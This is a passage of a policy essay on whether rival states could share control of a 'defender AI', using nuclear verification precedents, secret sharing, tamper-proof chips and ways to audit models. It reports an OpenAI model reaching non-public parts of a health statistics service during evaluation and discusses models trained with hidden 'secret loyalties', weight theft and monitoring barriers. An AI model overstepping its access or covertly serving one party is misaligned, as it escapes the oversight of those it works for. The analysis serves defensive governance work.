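In 1992 Russia, the weaker country, wanted a shared system and the United States was interested, but the plan lapsed after Clinton replaced Bush. Clinton's officials dropped it because they had other priorities, without having to break a promise or distrust Yeltsin. The danger that a successor would lose interest had been only a prediction when Reagan made his offer, but it came true within a year of Bush's. A joint defender would need money and a legal basis that could outlast the leaders who agreed to it.

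The talks after Lisbon reached the question of command, which Reagan and Gorbachev never discussed in detail. NATO wanted to be able to defend its members without Russia's help, which a single joint system would have prevented. Russia wanted some assurance that did not depend on NATO's good intentions, and linking two separate systems did not provide it. Trust between Obama and Medvedev could not settle this, because each had to plan for whoever came next, and by May 2012 Vladimir Putin was president of Russia again.

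These failures are still weaker evidence against a shared defender AI than they may seem. Russia didn't think it needed much protection from Iran, so it lost little by refusing NATO's terms. State B might be more flexible if rogue AIs were already shutting down its hospitals and banks. Also, none of these governments tried a system that needed both sides' consent to fire. American officials rejected Keyworth's idea of joint control while it was still a proposal, and NATO ruled out a single system before anyone had built one.

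## Have rivals ever run warning or inspection systems together?

Rivals have found it much easier to share inspections and warnings than to share weapons. Brazil and Argentina set up an agency in 1991 that still inspects nuclear plants in both countries. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, and American and Russian officers watched for missile launches together around New Year 2000. But the United States and Russia never opened the permanent warning centre they had agreed to, and American intelligence used the UN inspections of Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

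The only thing any of the successful systems could do to a member was report on it. A defender AI could do much more, so these cases are better precedents for sharing the information it collects than for sharing control of it.

### Brazil and Argentina

In the 1980s neither Argentina nor Brazil had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both had secretly learned to enrich uranium, which can fuel a power station or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium in 1983, and Brazil did the same in 1987. Each government told the other before announcing it publicly, and the two presidents later toured each other's plants.

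Brazil and Argentina originally planned for their nuclear commissions to inspect each other's countries without a joint agency, one of the agency's founders recalled in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. In January 1991 the two countries exchanged lists of their nuclear sites and materials and started improvised inspections, which gave them six months of practice before they signed a treaty that July. The treaty created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check that both countries keep its central promise, which is to use their nuclear material and plants only for peaceful purposes (ABACC, *Nuclear Verification in Argentina and Brazil*, 1997).

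ABACC kept the founders' idea of mutual inspection. Brazilians inspect the plants in Argentina and Argentines inspect those in Brazil, always accompanied by the plant's operator, according to ABACC. Before a trip, the inspectors attend a briefing at the agency and collect their instruments and metal seals. Afterwards they write a report, return the unused seals and update a common database. The news agency IPS reported that Brazilians made 58 inspection visits in 2009 and Argentines 60. ABACC says it had 98 inspectors and 45 surveillance cameras in 2025.

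ABACC's work is mostly bookkeeping. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, each country has to supply the designs of its plants, accounts of its nuclear material, operating records, and advance notice of international transfers. Inspectors check whether the material in the plant matches the accounts. If they find a serious discrepancy, ABACC can carry out a special inspection, but it can't close a plant or confiscate anything. If one country breaks the treaty, the other's main remedy is to suspend or leave the treaty.

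ABACC's question is narrow enough that a country can answer it without revealing everything. In 2004 Brazil kept the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, saying it was protecting their design. This annoyed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects both countries, but the inspectors eventually settled for a partial view because they could still measure the uranium going in and coming out.

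Antonio Oliveira, then ABACC's Argentine secretary, told IPS that the model could be very helpful in the Middle East, in Korea, or between India and Pakistan. That seems optimistic, because when Brazil and Argentina created ABACC, they had not fought each other for more than a century, neither had a bomb, and both had recently replaced military rulers with elected ones. ABACC was probably more a result of their better relations than a cause of them. India and Pakistan don't inspect each other, but they have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, even in years when they were fighting.

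### Measuring nuclear explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union were much more hostile to each other, so their Joint Verification Experiment is in some ways a more impressive case. In 1974 they had agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground. The United States had not ratified the treaty, partly because American officials suspected the Soviet Union of breaking it. They judged Soviet tests by the size of the seismic waves, but the hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried those waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion could look larger than it was.

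In August 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to measure an American nuclear explosion, and in September American scientists went to Kazakhstan to measure a Soviet one. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortened showed the size of the blast. The Soviet side preferred seismic instruments. Each team could compare the two methods on the same explosion and check its older records against an explosion of known size.

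The visitors had no say over whether or how the host tested. The experiment ended as planned after two explosions, and in 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed rules for measuring tests and brought the 1974 treaty into force. A cable so close to a bomb could have picked up signals that revealed something about the bomb's design, so the new rules allowed the host to fit a device that blocked those signals.

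The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, led to a worldwide network that monitors for nuclear tests. Its designers planned 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, most of which are now working. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. Local staff usually run the stations and send the data to Vienna, where an international team analyses it. Member states receive both the raw data and the analysis, and they, not the staff in Vienna, decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

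The network detected all six of the tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, but it can't order anybody to stop testing. The treaty has never entered into force, so inspectors can't yet be sent to suspicious sites. Once it does, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council will have to approve each inspection. The network has lasted anyway, helped by everyday uses such as tsunami warnings.

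The monitoring network depends on the countries that host its stations, though. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed several people and released radiation. Within days, some of the Russian stations that sample the air stopped sending data. Russia said that sharing the data was voluntary. The stations later resumed sending data, but other countries had gone without it when they most wanted it.

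### Two warning centres, one of which opened

Many people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because their programs stored years as two digits. Some worried that a Russian or American warning system would show an attack that wasn't happening. Russia had already had a scare in January 1995, when its radar crews spotted a research rocket rising from Norway and the alarm reached Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

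The two governments therefore set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at an air force base in Colorado. From late December until mid-January, about 20 Russian officers took turns sitting beside American officers and watching the American warning system's reports of missile launches, with telephone lines to Moscow. They could explain and reassure, but they had no authority over any missiles. The computers mostly worked properly. The American system detected short-range missiles that Russia was firing into Chechnya, and nobody mistook them for anything bigger. The center closed on schedule.

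The project had seemed in doubt earlier that year, when Russia stopped work on it in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Russia returned a few months later. The date of the possible failure was fixed, so neither side could put the work off until relations improved.

In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to make the arrangement permanent. Americans and Russians would staff a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow around the clock, and each side would share data on missile and space launches from its own satellites and radars. Like its predecessor, the centre would have had no power over either country's forces. It was supposed to open the following year, but the two governments couldn't agree on who would be liable for accidents or whether the United States should pay Russian taxes on the equipment. They kept endorsing the idea for years, but the centre still hadn't opened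 when the ten-year agreement expired in 2010.

Governments routinely solve tax and liability problems for embassies and joint ventures, and the two governments could probably have solved them here if either president had cared enough to insist. By then the turn of the millennium had passed without an accident, and the two countries were quarrelling about the American plan to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

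### Inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. Other governments lent inspectors to UNSCOM, with the United States and Britain among the main contributors. Iraq had no share in running it, so it was not a joint system like ABACC. UNSCOM's inspectors could in principle go anywhere, question officials, photograph the country from an American spy plane, and destroy the banned weapons they found.

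UNSCOM used these powers well for several years. It supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and helped expose a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having. But Iraq was hiding weapons, often using the same units that guarded Saddam Hussein. To find the weapons, UNSCOM began listening to those units' radios, with help from American and other intelligence services. The United States also used the inspections to collect signals for itself. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US spies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system, apparently without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

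The inspectors had already withdrawn in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Some of the targets were bases of the security units that the inspectors had been following. UNSCOM never went back. Its replacement employed inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments, as UNSCOM had.

The revelations showed that Iraq's fear of spying, which Coe and Vaynman use to explain its obstruction, was reasonable. They also gave governments that dislike inspectors a good example to cite.

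| System | Who staffed it | What data it handled | What it could order | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC, from 1991 | Brazilians and Argentines, each inspecting the other country | Plant designs, accounts and measurements of nuclear material | Special inspections | Still running |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Scientists from both sides | Measurements of two explosions | Nothing | As planned, followed by a treaty in force |
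| Test-monitoring network, from 1996 | Local operators and an international team | Vibrations, sounds and radioactive particles | Nothing yet | Still running |
| Year 2000 centre | Officers from both sides | Launch reports from the American system | Nothing | As planned |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, agreed in 2000 | Both sides, had it opened | Launch reports from both systems | Nothing | Never opened |
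| UNSCOM, 1991–1999 | Inspectors lent by governments other than Iraq's | Almost anything about banned weapons | Searches and destruction of weapons | Withdrawal, bombing and a spying scandal |

### What the lasting systems had in common

The successes suggest that rivals can run a system together when both sides staff it equally, its task is narrow, each side can check the data for itself, and it has no power to act. But each condition has at least one exception, and the Joint Data Exchange Center, which never opened, would have met them fairly well.

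Equal staffing probably matters most when people from one country enter secret places in the other. If a Brazilian inspector misused a visit, Argentina could respond in kind, but Iraq couldn't because it had no inspectors at American sites. The test-monitoring network doesn't need this balance because most of its instruments detect what has already left the test site. A defender AI that searches state B's computers is much more like an inspector than a seismometer, so B would be right to want its own people on the team.

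ABACC complicates the case for a narrow task, since it covers the whole nuclear industry of both countries. But everywhere they go, its inspectors check only whether any nuclear material is missing. UNSCOM had to find whatever Iraq had chosen to hide, which led it to investigate Saddam Hussein's bodyguards. A search for a rogue AI could easily become as broad. The AI might hide in a hospital, a bank or a military network, and a defender that has to search all of them will learn much that has nothing to do with rogue AIs.

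The Russians at the Year 2000 centre were looking at American data, so the condition that both sides can check the data wasn't fully met there either. But they could telephone Moscow and ask what Russia's own radars showed, and the arrangement lasted only a few weeks. Russia seems very unlikely to rely on an American feed for 20 years.

This condition may be the hardest to meet for AI. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in many countries at once, but the traces of a rogue AI are mostly in computer logs, which the computer's owner can edit or withhold. A and B could partly meet the condition by running decoy servers together in several countries and sending both governments a live copy of all activity on them. If a rogue AI broke into one, both governments would see it at the same time. The decoys would miss any rogue AI that didn't break into them, and a capable one might learn to avoid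 them.

The case against giving a shared system power is also unclear. UNSCOM's power to destroy weapons did a lot of good before the spying ruined its reputation. In Berlin, American, British, French and Soviet officers jointly ran an air safety centre from the end of 1945 until 1990, coordinating flights through the air corridors to West Berlin. The Soviet officers stayed even during the blockade of 1948–49, when their government was trying to cut the city off by land. They could refuse to guarantee a flight's safety but couldn't ground it.

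So rivals can share a routine operation, even when relations are very bad, if an accident would hurt all of them. But the air safety centre couldn't attack anyone, and UNSCOM used its powers on a defeated country that had never freely agreed to them. None of these cases involved two strong rivals sharing something that could break into either one's defences.

The four conditions also do not guarantee that a joint system will work. They come from a handful of cases, and none of them covers why the Joint Data Exchange Center failed, which was that neither government needed it badly enough. Sharing warnings about AI has no deadline like the one the Year 2000 centre had, though an accident could create one.

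### The American-Chinese incident channel

In 2026, the United States and China took a first step towards sharing AI warnings. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, China announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government had not made a matching statement when the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

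By September the US government was more interested. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's Associated Press report *Bessent* (2026). Experts have also proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, and human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

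At their Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for incidents. Statements from both governments confirmed this, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and they planned a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. But a week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the notification system as a future US proposal, so the details were probably far from settled.

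The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks but does not mention the incident channel. Afterward, Bessent praised an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the meeting came amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips, Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen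 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The channel is for sharing warnings and gives neither country any control over the other's AI. Little else about it is public. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Two days before Shenzhen, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that both points were still unclear and that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

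The threshold for reporting incidents is hard to set. EconoTimes also reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington might have considered the incident too minor to report, while Beijing might have considered it an American break-in. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes summarises, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

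Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that people should judge the new arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and might stop an accident from escalating. The arrangements don't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan also points out that China worries about AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, which could make it even harder to agree on what an incident is.

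Her reading seems right, and it puts the channel closer to the Year 2000 centre than to ABACC. But the officers at the centre in Colorado sat in the same room and looked at the same screens. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports that by several accounts the channel was just an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. In 1995, Norway's warning did not get from the officials who received it to the soldiers who needed it. A finance minister warned of a rogue AI in a power grid will have the same problem reaching the right engineer, and Bessent may not be in office when that happens.

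Yang mainly objects to using the hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model. That hotline suited nuclear weapons, which a few states keep in known places under a clear chain of command. AI isn't confined to governments. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, and American companies use them too. A dangerous flaw in such a model could show up first at a firm in a third country, which has no hotline to Washington or Beijing. Yang would have preferred a real early-warning system.

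He is probably right that a telephone line would be a poor way to discover a rogue AI, but it could still be useful once somebody has discovered one. If A's defender is about to enter servers in B, or has just done so by mistake, the two governments need to contact each other quickly, and a system for tracking flaws in commercial software wouldn't help them do that.

A bigger weakness is that the channel relies on governments to report their own embarrassments. In April 1986 the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station two days later. The American-Chinese channel has no comparable instruments. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, Washington would depend on Beijing knowing about it and choosing to call.

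The two governments could fix some of this without sharing secrets. They could name duty officers who understand AI, agree on a list of example incidents, and send each other test alerts every month. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The channel is much less likely to grow into a joint body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

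## How could rivals hold one AI system between them?

Rivals have shared systems that could only report on them. A defender AI could also attack them, so the rivals sharing it would want to be sure that none of them could run it alone or keep a copy after leaving the arrangement. If state A built the defender, state B would also want to know that A hadn't trained it to secretly serve A.

### Splitting the key

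The members could encrypt the weights and make sure no single member had the key. They could keep the key in a safe with a padlock for each member, but padlocks become impractical as the group grows. *How to Share a Secret* (1979), by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open, but no five can. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

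Shamir showed how to get the same result with arithmetic. His method divides a secret into *n* pieces, called shares, so that any *k* of them are enough to recover the secret, but any *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three states should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random number, say 5, and uses it to define the line

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* (modulo 11).

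"Modulo 11" means taking the remainder after dividing by 11, so 12 becomes 1. A's share is the value of the line at *x* = 1, which is 12, or 1 modulo 11. B's share is the value at *x* = 2, which is 17, or 6. A third state, C, gets the value at *x* = 3, which is 22, or 0.

Any two states can now find the secret, because two points fix a line. The line climbs by 5 from *x* = 1 to *x* = 2, so A and B subtract 5 from A's share to find the secret at *x* = 0. That gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the 11-hour clock. But A alone has only one point. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 lies on exactly one line through that point, so A's share leaves all eleven equally likely, and more computing power wouldn't help. To require three states instead of two, the members would use a curve that takes three points to fix.

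A real key would be a far larger number. The members would split the key rather than the weights, because each share is about as long as the secret and a large model's weights can fill many hard drives. They could also replace all the shares from time to time without changing the key, as *How to Share a Secret* points out. A spy who stole one share last year and another this year could not then combine them.

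B's safety depends heavily on who C is. If A and B are the only members and both shares are needed, losing either share makes the weights permanently unusable. Giving C a share, so that any two are enough, removes that danger but also lets A and C open the weights without B.

Splitting the key also does nothing about copies A may have kept from when it trained the defender. Splitting can protect only later versions, which the members would have to train together somewhere that neither A nor B controls.

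More importantly, this method protects the weights only in storage. The defender can't run on encrypted weights, so a machine has to decrypt them first, and whoever controls that machine may be able to copy them.

### Chips that obey several governments

The members could agree to run the defender only at sites they guard together, with staff from both sides in every room. This would stop a lone technician from plugging in a drive, but it might not stop a skilled engineer who had a good reason to work on the machines.

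*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the protection into the chips. Each AI chip would sit with its memory in a sealed enclosure, next to a small "guarantee processor" that checks what goes in and out. The weights would leave the enclosure only in encrypted form, and only other approved chips could decrypt them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe its keys and could also destroy the chip.

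A could then let B run the defender on chips in B's own country. B could use it in private, and A couldn't take it back, but B couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. Both states would have the same sealed system, whereas with OpenSeek each country would have adjusted its own version. This arrangement alone would still be technology sharing. For joint control, the chips would also have to require the other members' consent.

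*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how rivals could approve changes to a chip's rules. In the basic version, a chip accepts new rules only if a few approvers, probably the major powers, have all signed them with secret digital keys. The members could instead require *k* of *n* votes, but a major power would probably insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise vote for rules that slowed down its chips in particular.

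Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without current rules would lock. Otherwise a member could agree to stricter rules and never install them. But expiry would also let any approver threaten to shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign the next set. A member that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could carry out that threat and keep its own chips running.

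Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the approvers extend the old rules while the members argue about new ones. But if one approver is enough, A could sign stricter rules in public and quietly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder in a larger group. With only two members, a majority means both, so either could block an extension. A and B would have to decide whether they worried more about blocked extensions or secret ones.

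Rivals would also have to agree on who makes the chips. People have long suspected the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, and Chinese officials would probably expect an American lock to be weakened too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could make its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so each side would need to trust only its own. Or each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure that the other couldn't open. Duplicating parts would raise the cost, but perhaps only from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

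Inspectors would also take finished devices apart, choosing them at random. If they examined one in every thousand and a saboteur had slipped in 1,000 bad ones, they would have a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

chance of finding at least one. This is a reasonable defence against cheating on a large scale. But Aarne and Petrie also say that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and the same inspection would catch a single bad device only 0.1 percent of the time. A joint body that needed just a few hundred devices could buy twice as many and take half of them apart, which would raise that chance to 50 percent.

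None of this was ready in 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described the devices as "conceptual hardware modules". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimated that chips with the protection built in would displace other chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on them. Protection added to existing chips would be ready sooner but easier to defeat. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under an American standard for tamper-proof cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but it was unclear how well they would resist an attack by a government.

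A shared defender would need much less than this. Petrie and Aarne were considering chips spread through the world's data centres, where the owner might have months alone with the hardware. The defender's chips could all be kept at a few sites guarded by both sides, so an attacker would have to get past the guards as well as the enclosure. Locks, seals and cameras might be enough to start with.

Even perfect chips could enforce only rules about who must approve a use, not what the use is for. Petrie and colleagues point out that when a model searches a computer system for flaws, nothing in the computation shows whether somebody means to repair the flaws or exploit them. Searching for flaws is most of what a defender does, so the members would still need people to judge each operation.

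### Leaving with a copy

The planners of 1946 wanted to spread nuclear plants among countries so that nobody could gain much by seizing one. Seizure by force would be less of a problem for a defender AI, because the joint body could erase it, which nobody can do to a stockpile of plutonium. If A's army stormed the site, the enclosures could wipe their keys almost at once, and A would capture some ordinary chips and a file it couldn't read. The other members could then restart the defender elsewhere from an encrypted backup, as long as they still held enough shares of the key.

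Quiet theft by an insider would be a much bigger problem. Even if the joint body noticed the theft, it couldn't get the copy back or be sure how many more the thief had made.

The members could at least make copying slow. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the joint body limits traffic out of the site to one megabit per second. Smuggling the weights out over the network would take about 93 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. But the defender needs that connection to reach other people's machines. The members would want to raise the limit during a serious outbreak, which would make the weights easier to steal.

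How useful a copy of the defender is depends partly on how much computing power its holder has. Aarne and Petrie note that somebody could break the rules on a small scale with a few compromised chips but would need many to do so on a large scale. If each running copy needed eight chips, a joint body with 80,000 chips could run 10,000 copies, while a thief with 80 chips could run only ten, too few to clear a rogue AI from a million servers.

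A few chips might still be enough to attack B. A single successful break-in cost about $50 of computing in the British tests of OpenAI's models, and a thief who wanted to blind one radar network would not need to search the whole internet. A thief with no chips could study the weights to learn how to hide from the defender, or sell them to someone who would. A, the member B fears most, has plenty of data centres, so a shortage of computing power would hold back criminals and small states much more than it would A. But A gains the least from stealing the weights if it could train something just as good itself, whereas B might gain years.

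Aarne and Petrie built a simple model of whether two powers would stay in an agreement on AI, and it also helps with a shared defender. Staying is worth 1 to each side. Breaking out first is worth

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*,

where *W* is the value of winning the race that follows, *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *p* is the chance that whoever breaks out first will win. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If *W* is 1.5, *d* is 10 percent and *p* is 75 percent, breaking out is worth 1.01, so a member would have almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

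Good custody mainly lowers *p*, A's chance of winning. If the locks and guards cut *p* to 60 percent, breaking out would be worth only 0.81. But *W*, the value A puts on winning, matters just as much. If *W* were 2 instead of 1.5, breaking out would be worth 1.08 even with the better locks.

Very strong locks could also raise *p*. If A secretly found a way around the restrictions, B might need a long time to remove them from its own chips, and A could use that time to build a lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only verifies what members do would probably be more stable than one that restricts their chips, because a member that caught the other cheating could respond immediately. This argument is weaker if the defender runs only on the joint body's machines, since B's own chips would be unrestricted, and stronger if B has also put its own data centres under the shared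 rules.

### Whose side is it on?

Even if all of this works and nobody can run or copy the defender alone, it might still have a hidden loyalty to A. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say a model has a "secret loyalty" if somebody has trained it to pursue their goals covertly in many different situations. A defender loyal to A might overlook A's own covert systems while searching for rogue AI, or pass A some of what it learned in B's networks, and tests can miss such behaviour.

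Nobody can check a model's weights line by line, as an engineer can check an ordinary program. Banerjee and Aarne accept that people may never be certain a model is sound. Besides testing, they recommend auditable records of the training data, tighter security wherever people train and run models, and monitoring that can block bad behaviour while the model is in use.

Arms controllers have worked for decades on a similar problem with a much simpler machine. Suppose a country says that a sealed container holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead. A foreign inspector wants to measure it, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The two sides therefore need an instrument that takes the full measurement but displays only whether the container passes. The host worries that the instrument will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. Both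 usually want to be the last to examine it in private, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012).

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such an instrument from 1996 to 2002 through the Trilateral Initiative. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes their design. The device would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was of a type suitable for weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed amount, and it would answer only yes or no. Its computers would have no hard drives and as little software as possible, and opening the device during a secret measurement would cut the power and erase the data.

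The inspector could also test the instrument on unclassified material, with all the data visible. The parts that measured plutonium were connected to the parts that handled secrecy only by power. Langner and colleagues wrote that the measuring parts could not detect whether a measurement was secret, so they would behave the same way in a test as in real use.

The instrument was harder to build than its design suggests. Two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secret mode, and engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because the secrecy also hid the error messages. The three parties never fully worked out how to prove to one party that equipment was genuine without making another trust it less. In 2002 new governments in Washington and Moscow declared the project a success and ended it, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral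 Initiative* (2014). The agreements that would have put it into practice never followed.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Their instrument showed a green light if the container held the declared material and a red one if it didn't, as Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) explains. They designed it together from cheap, standard parts, and each built a prototype. An inspector could ask the host to replace any module with a spare, then take the original to examine. For a 2009 exercise, the countries exchanged roles. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a country dismantling a bomb, and British inspectors used the instrument on a harmless stand-in for the bomb's core.

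Inspectors sometimes needed more than a good instrument. In a 2010 exercise in Britain, the hosts withheld the building's plans and the container's design. The Norwegian inspectors left with an incomplete picture and wondered whether the hosts could have faked a measurement. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) concluded that the instrument was still a research tool and would be difficult to use in practice.

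The same paper says that checks must give high confidence no matter how little the two states trust each other. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about arms treaties. For a defender AI, that confidence would have to come from how the members built and checked the system.

### What works for a trained model

One of the arms controllers' methods is random choice. The host prepares several identical instruments, and the inspector picks one to use and another to take home and dismantle. If there are ten, the host's best gamble is to rig five, which gives it a 28 percent chance that the inspector will use a rigged one and dismantle an unrigged one. If the inspector dismantles three, the host's best chance falls to 13 percent. This assumes that the inspector can recognise a rigged instrument after taking it apart. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the method can become cumbersome and expensive.

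Random choice would work well for the defender's chips and enclosures but not for its weights. Every copy of the weights is the same, so if A hid a loyalty in the defender, every copy has it, and B might not find it by taking one apart. It is simpler to check that the machines are running the weights the members tested, because identical copies have the same short digital fingerprint, which the members can calculate and compare.

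B could also spot-check the record of how the defender was trained. If the members kept every batch of data and saved the weights at regular intervals, B could pick some of those intervals at random, repeat the training and check that it got nearly the same weights. This would make it risky for A to falsify the record. B would still have to judge for itself whether the data in an honest record was harmless.

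Simplicity is the hardest method to apply, because nobody knows how to build a capable defender out of simple parts. But the members could put a simple barrier around a complicated model. The barrier might pass on the defender's commands only to addresses that both sides had approved, and log everything that went through. B's engineers could check the barrier without understanding the model, and the barrier would keep even a disloyal defender out of B's missile-warning network. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a later arms-control design that separates an instrument's hardware from its built-in software so that both sides can trust it more easily. The barrier could be divided the same way, with one state supplying the machine and the other the code.

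A barrier can stop a defender from acting but can't make it act. If A had trained the defender to overlook A's own covert systems, the barrier would have no forbidden command to block. And if a rogue AI got into B's missile-warning network, the barrier would keep the defender out unless B agreed to open it.

This leaves joint design, which probably matters most for the weights. MacArthur and colleagues advise each side to refuse any "black box", meaning any part of an instrument that it doesn't fully understand. If the members start from the model that A has already trained, the whole defender is a black box to B. They would do better to train a new model together, with engineers from both countries approving the data and watching the training from the first day.

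Joint training would require A to do a second training run and share much of its know-how with B, and A might reasonably fear that one of B's engineers would plant a loyalty to B in the system. MacArthur and colleagues assumed that both sides wanted their agreement to succeed, and joint training would depend even more on that assumption.

A cheaper possibility is to adapt the paired processors that Aarne and Petrie suggest for chips. A's model would propose each action, and the system would carry it out only if a separate model, trained by B, approved. B's model could also search for rogue AI that A's model had missed. A hidden loyalty to A in A's model would then do much less harm, because B would not be relying on that model alone. But B's model would have to be nearly as capable as A's to understand what A's model was doing, and B would have less need for A's model if it had one that capable.

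## Who would decide to use a shared defender, and could they decide in time?

Encryption and guards can stop any one member from running a shared defender alone, but the members still have to agree on when to run it. If they vote on every use, they may take hours to approve an action that is needed within minutes, and the member whose computers the defender would enter will have the strongest reason to refuse. The members would probably do best to agree in advance on a short list of limited actions that the defender can take immediately, and to vote only on the rest.

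Governments have tried several times to put weapons under a common authority. Most attempts failed, and in two of them nobody settled who would give the order to fire.

### Bombers for the League of Nations

Between the world wars, many people expected bombers to destroy whole cities in the next war. One popular remedy was an international air force. *World police for world peace* (2009), a historian's paper, explains that countries would have handed command of some or all of their military aircraft to a higher authority, probably the League of Nations. Some people welcomed this as the beginning of a world state, and others feared it for the same reason.

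André Tardieu, the French war minister, took the idea to a disarmament conference in Geneva in February 1932. The French Delegation (1932) proposed different rules for bombers depending on their weight. Countries would hand over the heaviest ones to the League, which would decide where to station them and organise their command. Countries could keep medium bombers if they let the League inspect them and promised to lend them for common action against an aggressor. They could do as they liked with light ones. Only a service under the League could run large airliners, because a country might turn those into bombers.

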